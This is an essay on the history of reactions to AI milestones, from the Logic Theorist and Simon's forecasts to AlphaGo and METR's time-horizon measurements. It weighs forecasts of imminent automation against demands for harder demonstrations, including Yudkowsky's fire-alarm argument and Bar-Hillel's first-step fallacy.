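# How people react to new deep learning results: claims of imminent automation and demands for harder demonstrations

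## The two reactions and their history before deep learning

Two reactions recur in the history of artificial intelligence (AI) when a computer system does something no machine has done before. Some people conclude that machines will soon do all similar work. Others reply that the result proves little, and name something harder that would impress them. Both reactions are older than deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, which is behind most current AI systems.

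Both reactions appear in an exchange from the early 1960s about Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Theorem Machine (1959), a program for proving theorems of school geometry. The program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, without adding any line to the figure, by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. If AB = AC, then triangles ABC and ACB agree in two sides and the angle between them, so they are congruent, and the angle at B equals the angle at C. W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, wrote in a review that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice" this proof. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Those three years had passed when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, traced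 the isosceles proof to Pappus, around AD 300, and remarked that the field was still a long way from the important new theorem its leaders had promised.

Gelernter's forecast is an automation claim, meaning a statement, based on a new result, that AI will soon do a whole kind of work. Dreyfus's remark about the important theorem is a harder-task demand, meaning a reply that a result proves little until the system does something harder. His discovery about Pappus corrects a mistake about what was new and fits neither category. An enthusiast could have accepted it and kept the forecast.

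### What a result can be evidence of

A demonstration is a public showing of a system doing a task, whether a staged display, a match, a benchmark score or a published proof. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual score of a system π on a set of tasks M as a weighted average:

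Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

R(π, μ) is the system's performance on task μ, E is the expected value (the average over many tries), and p(μ) is the weight of each task. One can also report only the worst or best result across tasks. The choice matters in arguments about progress because when the people giving a demonstration pick the task, the result is close to the best case. Hernández-Orallo notes that researchers who choose their own test problems can produce a best-case score that looks like an average. An employer often needs a measure closer to the worst case, since one bad failure can cost more than many successes save.

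For most of the period described below, chess was a proxy task, meaning a task that people use as evidence of a wider ability that is hard to test directly. The inference requires the task to be representative of the ability, and it fails if someone can build a system that does the task without that ability.

Doing a task, doing it reliably and replacing the people who do it are also three different things. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told an audience that a computer was designing small standard electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the final design. The blog Conversable Economist reprints the passage in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). So the computer did the task, but its designs may not have worked when a customer wanted something unusual. Whether the firm then employed fewer engineers depends on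 what other work its engineers did.

Machine translation had already shown how wide the first of these gaps can be. By 1954 researchers had a mechanical dictionary that translated text item by item. According to Dreyfus, after ten more years and about $16 million of government money, no program could choose the right word from context, and the Harvard Computation Laboratory had dropped its work on Russian.

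### Turing's "emotional concept"

Alan Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* ends with a section called "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". Turing argues there that whether we call behaviour intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing we observe. If we can explain and predict what a machine does, we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in it. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent, because one of them has found out the rules of its behaviour.

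Turing was initially content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces his change of mind to two critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi. Between June and December 1949, they dismissed chess as unimpressive because rules govern it, and asked for mastery of human language instead. Turing responded in his 1950 paper with the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer unrestricted questions so well that an ordinary interrogator takes it for a human being. On this account, the most famous test in the field began as a concession to a demand for a harder task, and the critics made that demand before any machine could play good chess.

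Gonçalves holds that large language models now pass Turing's test, more than seventy years after it was proposed, and his article ends with a reply to people who say that passing it teaches nothing about AI. He writes as Turing's advocate, and not everyone would agree that the models pass. Whether or not they do, critics replaced chess with conversation as the demonstration they wanted, and some later critics rejected conversation too.

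### The Logic Theorist and the forecasts of 1957

The first result to set off a large automation claim was the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon built in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems in logic. It searched for proofs using heuristics, rules of thumb that limited the possibilities to try. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

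One of the Logic Theorist's proofs was more elegant than the original. Swarthmore College's course page *The Logic Theorist and its children* says the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was "evidently unwilling" to publish a paper with a machine as co-author. The word "evidently" marks this as an inference, and another account in circulation says the editors saw no interest in a new proof of an elementary theorem. If that account is right, the journal's refusal was a small example of the demand for a harder demonstration.

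Theorem proving impressed people because they took it as a sign of intelligence more broadly. Pamela McCorduck, who knew the founders and wrote the field's first history, recalls in her memoir *This Could Be Important* (chapter *Allen Newell*) that the Logic Theorist and its successor seemed to confirm an idea as old as Aristotle, that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. This sign soon looked less reliable, because Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without any heuristics. Dreyfus took this as a sign that proving the theorems didn't require heuristics, the human-like part of the Logic Theorist.

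Simon drew the large conclusion in a speech. He forecast that within ten years a digital computer would

- be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competition;
- discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value;

and that most psychological theories would by then be written as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about the features of such programs.

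Writers usually date these forecasts to 1958, when Simon and Newell published them in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. But Simon gave the speech on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, so the ten years ended in November 1967. Retellings also change other details. In a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, a chess player dates the speech to 1956 and calls it a presidential inaugural. Conversable Economist's reprint cuts off the fourth forecast at "qualitative statements", which makes an odd and specific claim about psychology almost empty. Simon set no ten-year limit on his most ambitious claim, that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems that the human mind handles. He said only that this would happen "in a visible future". He also warned that there were still very few successful programs of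 this kind, but people who quote the forecasts seldom mention this.

The same chess player remembers his reaction: "I laughed, because I knew too much about chess." Others wanted more than Simon had offered. Dreyfus cites a Russian cyberneticist who called Simon's ten-year estimate conservative, and Fred Gruenberger, a RAND researcher who thought the goal should be a program better than any man could be, not just a world champion.

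Meanwhile, reports about chess programs became more favorable faster than the programs improved. Newell, Shaw and Simon called their chess program "not yet fully debugged" in 1958 but said it was good in the opening. At a meeting of philosophers in 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener said that machines could answer the moves of a master game correctly up to some point in the middle game, and the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game". Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. No computer was chess champion in November 1967. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) says that later in his career Newell turned increasingly to the limitations and inflexibilities of the early programs.

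### The perceptron, and twenty years for all human work

Within a day of a demonstration, the press could report expectations that went far beyond what it had shown. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The reporters saw an IBM computer learn, after about fifty trials, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Later writers often attributed these expectations to Rosenblatt instead.

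The best-known reply came in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple type of perceptron cannot decide certain questions about a picture, such as whether a figure is all in one piece, unless the network grows without limit along with the picture. Neural networks then lost favour for well over a decade. Networks with many layers, to which the proofs did not apply, now see, talk and write. The Navy's list therefore looks less foolish than it did in 1970, but fifty trials with marked cards were not enough evidence for it.

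By the mid-1960s the hopes and fears had reached business readers. In *Fortune*, Burck's *Will the computer outwit man* (1964) described the computer as the first invention to show something of what people call intelligence, and compared it to Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. A year later Simon made his broadest forecast, writing in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. The forecast had not come true by 1985. It was about technical capability, however. Simon treated employment as a matter of economics and expected people to keep the jobs where they had a comparative advantage, but quotations of the forecast tend to omit this.

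### Dreyfus at the chessboard

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* as a consultant to RAND, the research corporation where Newell and Simon did much of their work. RAND released it over Newell and Simon's objections (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and described early success on simple tasks as generally followed by diminishing returns, though he allowed that pattern recognition had had no easy early successes. He compared the claim of steady progress to a man climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon, an early statement of what writers now call the first-step fallacy. He also wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

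Two years later, Dreyfus lost to a chess program by Richard Greenblatt in a game that Papert, then at MIT, had arranged. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) reports with some pleasure that the program trounced him. The newsletter *SIGART* printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about the programs of 1965 and had not made a prediction.

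Dreyfus was right about that sentence. It is in the present tense, and the popular story, in which a philosopher declares that computers will never play decent chess and promptly loses to one, mistakes it for a prediction. But the rest of the paper does make predictions. It places chess among the activities in which significant developments must await "computers of an entirely different sort", and it says that programmers are near the limit of what they can achieve. Papert therefore asked whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because the program played good tournament chess but was not world champion, then his thesis was reduced to the claim that machines would not be superhuman, which optimists could accept while still expecting a lot from machines. If he said yes, then his method for locating the limit had failed in the one case that anyone could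 check.

Papert's argument is good, but his memo is an unfinished draft, he thought Dreyfus incompetent, and he himself called the game a debating point. One win over a philosopher is weak evidence about the limits of programming. Papert's better observation was that Dreyfus kept asking whether computers can play chess, yes or no, when the sensible answer in 1967 was that some computers could play it to some degree.

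### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

The chess forecast came true in May 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. *Newsweek* had called the match "The Brain's Last Stand" on its cover. Critics answered that the machine had won by brute force, examining enormous numbers of positions without understanding any of them. Hernández-Orallo goes further and says that it was the research team that defeated Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer.

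The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is an unusually clear case because he had written down his standard beforehand. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat every human player. After an earlier version of Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a game in February 1996, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. His response can be read as evading his earlier standard or as learning something about chess.

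Attention then moved to go, which has many more possible moves than chess and positions that are harder to score. In July 1997 the same newspaper quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at go. Nearly nineteen years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a system from Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo was already a deep-learning system, with networks that had learned from records of human games and then from play against itself.

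DeepMind said the methods behind the result were general and that it hoped to extend them to problems such as climate modelling and the analysis of disease. Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied in 2017 with a list of the properties that make go convenient for a machine. Nothing in the game is hidden or random, a perfect simulator exists, and the computer can play millions of games to find out what works. A robot that has to pick objects out of a bin has few of these advantages. That same year, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a higher standard without using any human games, but it did not address the difficulties the robot faces.

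### Two opposite errors

Researchers call what they think Hofstadter did the AI effect, which is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said that this was not thinking. The slogan "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" is known as Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and became famous through Hofstadter's book. Tesler later said that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which is about what people will admire rather than the boundaries of a research field. Another line, that as soon as it works no one calls it AI any more, is attributed to John McCarthy. It seems to come from colleagues' recollections published around his death in 2011, so its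 exact wording is doubtful.

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has. It is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum was dismayed that people came to believe it understood them after talking to it only briefly. Some believed this even though they knew how simple the program was.

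Gonçalves calls the two effects conceptual duals and finds both in Turing's remarks of 1948. An observer who cannot predict the machine is prone to the ELIZA effect, and one who has worked out its rules is prone to the AI effect. Gonçalves reads Turing as wanting ordinary people as interrogators partly because he expected experts to explain the intelligence away. The two effects are not exact opposites, because the ELIZA effect is a mistake about a particular program, while the AI effect is a judgment about whether success at a whole task is evidence of intelligence. That judgment is a mistake only if success really was evidence. When a machine plays chess well by searching millions of positions, people learn that chess can be played well that way, and they have reason to trust it somewhat less as a proxy for intelligence.

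The two effects also don't correspond exactly to the two reactions. Simon knew every rule of the programs that prompted his forecasts, so an illusion about a machine's inner life can't explain them. Jefferson and Polanyi asked for demonstrations of language before there was a good chess program, so they weren't explaining away one's success.

These episodes are chosen examples, so they can't show that every advance draws both reactions. Historians and polemicists remember the cases with a quotable forecast and a quotable reply, and books have repeated the same few for decades; the game researcher Julian Togelius later wrote an essay about the "times we solved AI". Simon's 1957 speech also praised a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, but there was no famous quarrel over that program. A fair test would start from a list of results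 chosen without regard to how people received them, and then look for the reactions.

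## The case that a new result means automation is near

A claim that automation is near needs some reason to think that one success will lead to others. In 1957, Simon based his claim on only a few successful programs. People who make such claims today can point to how deep learning works and to several years of measurements. Some also argue, on grounds of risk, that even people who doubt the forecasts should not wait for proof.

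### One method, many tasks

The Logic Theorist's authors wrote its heuristics for logic, and a chess program needed different ones. A deep-learning engineer instead collects examples, or sets up a score for a network to maximise, and a general procedure adjusts the network's connections until the results improve. The generality argument starts from this difference. Its premises are that

- the same procedure has succeeded at tasks with little in common, such as recognising objects, transcribing speech, playing go and writing code;
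- it needed little knowledge specific to each task, so its successes reflect the method more than the ingenuity of the people who applied it;
- the tasks that remain resemble the solved ones in whatever respect made the method work.

If all of this holds, success at one task is evidence that the method will succeed at the next. Suppose that a general method would succeed at an unfamiliar task nine times in ten, and a narrow method three times in ten. One success then triples the odds that the method is general. This calculation overstates the evidence if researchers publicise their successes but not their failures, because a narrow method would then also seem to succeed most of the time.

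The second premise explains how someone could dismiss Deep Blue but take AlphaGo seriously. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued that Deep Blue's win had mostly taught people about chess, whereas AlphaGo's designers had applied relatively general techniques to Go. He concluded that existing techniques would achieve more than he had expected.

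In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the third premise in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* They described a "central dogma" of the field, that solving a new learning problem only requires collecting training examples. They thought this belief hid large differences between problems of perception, judgment and predicting people's lives, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. Better image recognition, for example, does not make job performance more predictable.

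Narayanan and Kapoor also gave historical reasons for the overconfidence. Neural-network researchers spent decades hearing what their networks could not do and then proved many of the sceptics wrong, so they tend to dismiss doubts about crime prediction as more of the same. Machine learning found many of its uses in advertising and product recommendation, where failures do little harm, and the field got used to calling a problem solved once a system did well on a benchmark. Technologists also see only the output of other people's professions. Narayanan and Kapoor compared them to an inventor of the typewriter who announces that it will make journalists obsolete. They conceded that each of these attitudes had some truth behind it, and that deep learning is quite general compared with earlier methods.

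The generality argument has held up better since 2022 than their essay suggested it would. A single language model can now write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and draft legal arguments. Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for a system with roughly the range of human mental abilities. The best model in one field may not be the best in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee splits up the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These gaps are fairly small and both models are strong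 in both fields, which is roughly what the generality argument predicts.

Judgment is a clearer limit. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system practises against a score. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with tasks that require more judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The source for these results is Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Kapoor said he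 was not surprised.

The third premise is therefore plausible for tasks that can be scored easily and reliably, and much weaker for other tasks. This narrower argument still covers a good deal of paid work, but not crime prediction, where the data may contain little information about what a person will do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend argument's premises are that some measure of useful ability has grown exponentially for years, that nothing is about to stop the growth, and that the measure will reach the length of real projects if the growth continues. One can make this argument without knowing why the method works. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced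 the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

To compute a horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, which one can write as

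P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For a chance of 0.8, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). If β stays about the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and both double at the same rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original values for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a fraction of less than a fifth.

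People often misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes people. Models usually finish several times faster. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

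### The figures, and where they stop being reliable

METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives those estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.5. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
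| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

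At 80% success the horizons are much shorter. If GPT-4's curve was as steep as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was well under a minute. On METR's older tasks, o3 and Claude Opus 4 reached 20 minutes and GPT-5 reached 25. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about an hour, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours on METR's chart. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar when reliability is the main problem, and that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. In answer to a similar question, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that it expects the trend at 99% to look much the same.

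On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps the curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's value fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. The table's earlier rows predate the correction.

A larger problem is that the models now solve almost all the long tasks, so few remain to show where their limits are. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the value for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

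The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR changed its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length.

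### How far the trend can carry a forecast

A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a working month in about 14 months. If it doubled every seven months, it would take about two years. People who expected the trend to continue have lately been too cautious, if anything. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

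The trend might also speed up if AI systems help to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) reported on an 11-week investigation at the company. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its internal capability index (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Outsiders can't check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

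The best evidence against a simple extrapolation comes from AI companies' data on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That is fast progress, but it suggests a 50% horizon of only a few hours on OpenAI's own work, whereas METR's benchmark had already given at least 16 hours for a model tested in the spring. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would imply. His adjustment is open to dispute, but it raises OpenAI's figure and so works against his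 conclusion. Forecasts of when AI can do month-long projects should start from the lower figures, and it is still uncertain how fast those will grow.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly AI scores on a hard benchmark can rise. It is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of its original 50 problems. Epoch then found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems now score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

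The two scores come from different problem sets, so the corrections may account for some of the rise, but they can't account for most of it. Even if two fifths of the original Tier 4 problems had been unusable, a model that could solve the rest would have scored about 60%. Still, a benchmark that goes from 5% to saturation in 14 months is little help in predicting what comes next, because it has no harder problems left to test models on.

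### Why Yudkowsky would not wait for a decisive demonstration

In his 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that nobody could say when AGI would arrive, and that this was a reason to start preparing at once.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people fear looking foolish, so they act calm and then assume each other's calm is real. A fire alarm makes leaving socially acceptable because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, even though smoke under a door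 is stronger evidence of a fire.

The argument assumes that people will hold back from acting on ambiguous signs of AGI for the same reason the students did, and that every sign short of AGI itself will be ambiguous. If both assumptions hold, people who wait for a clear sign will start too late.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with cases in which even the inventors failed to foresee their own success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also lists what leading researchers had said would convince them that AGI was near: seeing how to build it with their current tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, or being impressed by a machine's intelligence in ways that still seemed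 magical to them. He expected all of these to happen only at the very end. His historical cases are a biased sample, though, since few people remember the inventors who said fifty years and were right. Yudkowsky grants that such inventors existed, but argues that their confidence felt the same to them as it did to the inventors who were wrong.

At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time scored between 50 and 60%.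 In an essay, Yudkowsky cites a paper, submitted at most 44 days after the conference, with a score of up to 70%. Language models passed 90% in 2019, probably just after the two years were up.

Yudkowsky's question requires sceptics to say in advance what will not happen, whereas they can ask for a harder task without predicting anything. The panel's hesitation was good evidence that its members could not rule out much over two years, and so had little basis for confidence about longer periods. It was not evidence that AGI was close, and the same uncertainty is also a reason to doubt anyone who gives a date for automation.

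The argument is best understood as weighing the sacrifice C that early preparation requires against the loss L it would prevent if AGI arrives soon. If the probability of that is p, preparing is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, so even a small p is enough if L is large enough. This reasoning works well for safety research, which requires little compared with the loss it might prevent. It works less well for advice to abandon a profession, because following that advice means giving up a career.

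Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers about the field's future, replied in 2021 in *Beyond Fire Alarms*. She accepts that groups can get stuck in this way, and calls them "groupstruck", but she doubts that embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky thinks, because a student who sees two calm companions also has some evidence that the smoke is harmless. She also questions whether alarms usually work by creating common knowledge, and whether a group needs an alarm to act. Evidence can build up, and a few people who act early can make it easier for others to follow. If she is right, people may still respond in time even if there is never a decisive sign.

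Events in autumn 2026 give some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace. After METR's report on Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected this and similar warnings, along with a sceptic's complaint that the redacted report "is missing too much". Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of dispute over the evidence, but people acted before it was settled. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a voluntary slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. That looks more like Grace's gradual process than a room in which nobody moves, though calling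 for a slowdown falls far short of carrying one out.

### From capability to replaced work

The generality and trend arguments are about what AI systems will be able to do, and Yudkowsky's is about preparing for that. None of them shows that employers will replace workers. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human times it uses to measure task length are closer to those of a new hire or outside contractor than to those of someone who already knows the project. Its tasks come mainly from software and related fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work that few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of limited resources.

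A job also combines tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. A researcher who hands over the monitoring still has to do the other tasks. Geoffrey Hinton reasoned from a task to a whole profession in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists. In 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would soon write nearly all code, but that was a forecast about a task.

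AI researchers themselves have trouble connecting progress on tasks to the automation of jobs. In a survey of 352 of them led by Grace, one group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated the same for every occupation. The first group's combined forecast gave an even chance within 44 years, and the second group's within 121 years. Both questions were about what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the 77-year difference.

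## The case for asking for a harder demonstration first

People who ask for a harder demonstration may accept the result they have just seen but doubt how much it shows about the work that remains. The solved part of a problem may be much easier than the rest, some difficulties may appear only after the first part is solved, and a high score on a test may not measure the ability the test is named after. These people therefore want to see the system do something it would probably fail to do without the wider ability.

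### The first-step fallacy

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration of a computer translating between languages, and it made the front page of *The New York Times*. According to John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, the Russian-English system had only 250 words and six grammar rules, but it raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

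The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) explains why many of them believed that a working system was close. They had solved a large number of problems quickly, and an expert could often make good use of the output. But they had solved the simplest problems first, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed".

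Bar-Hillel had made a similar complaint about AI more broadly. When John McCarthy proposed a program with common sense, Bar-Hillel replied that the gap between the plan and its execution was enormous, and that he was not yet persuaded anyone had taken even the first step across it. *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reprints the exchange. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, credits Bar-Hillel with the term "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating an early success as the start of a continuous path to the final goal. Hubert Dreyfus made the term well known and passed on his brother Stuart's version of the tree and the moon, in which the climber is a monkey.

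An early success supports a forecast only if a method that will reach the goal is more likely to have that success than one that will stall. Suppose a method has a 95% chance of solving the easy part of a problem, whether or not it can solve the hard part. Solving the easy part is then no evidence that it can solve the hard part. A harder task provides better evidence because a method that is going to stall would probably fail at it.

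Bar-Hillel gave an example in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, because each ambiguous word multiplies the number. If a program settles all but four of the words, and those four have three renderings each, 3⁴ = 81 possibilities remain. Although the program has eliminated more than 99% of the combinations, someone who picked one of the 81 at random would almost always be wrong, and the remaining four words are the ones its methods could not settle. Bar-Hillel thought that the last 20% of such work would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent would remain out of reach.

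He illustrated the hard part with the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a child who has been looking for his toy box and finds it. English readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or rule of grammar contains this fact. When Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine such knowledge, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, and that even this would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

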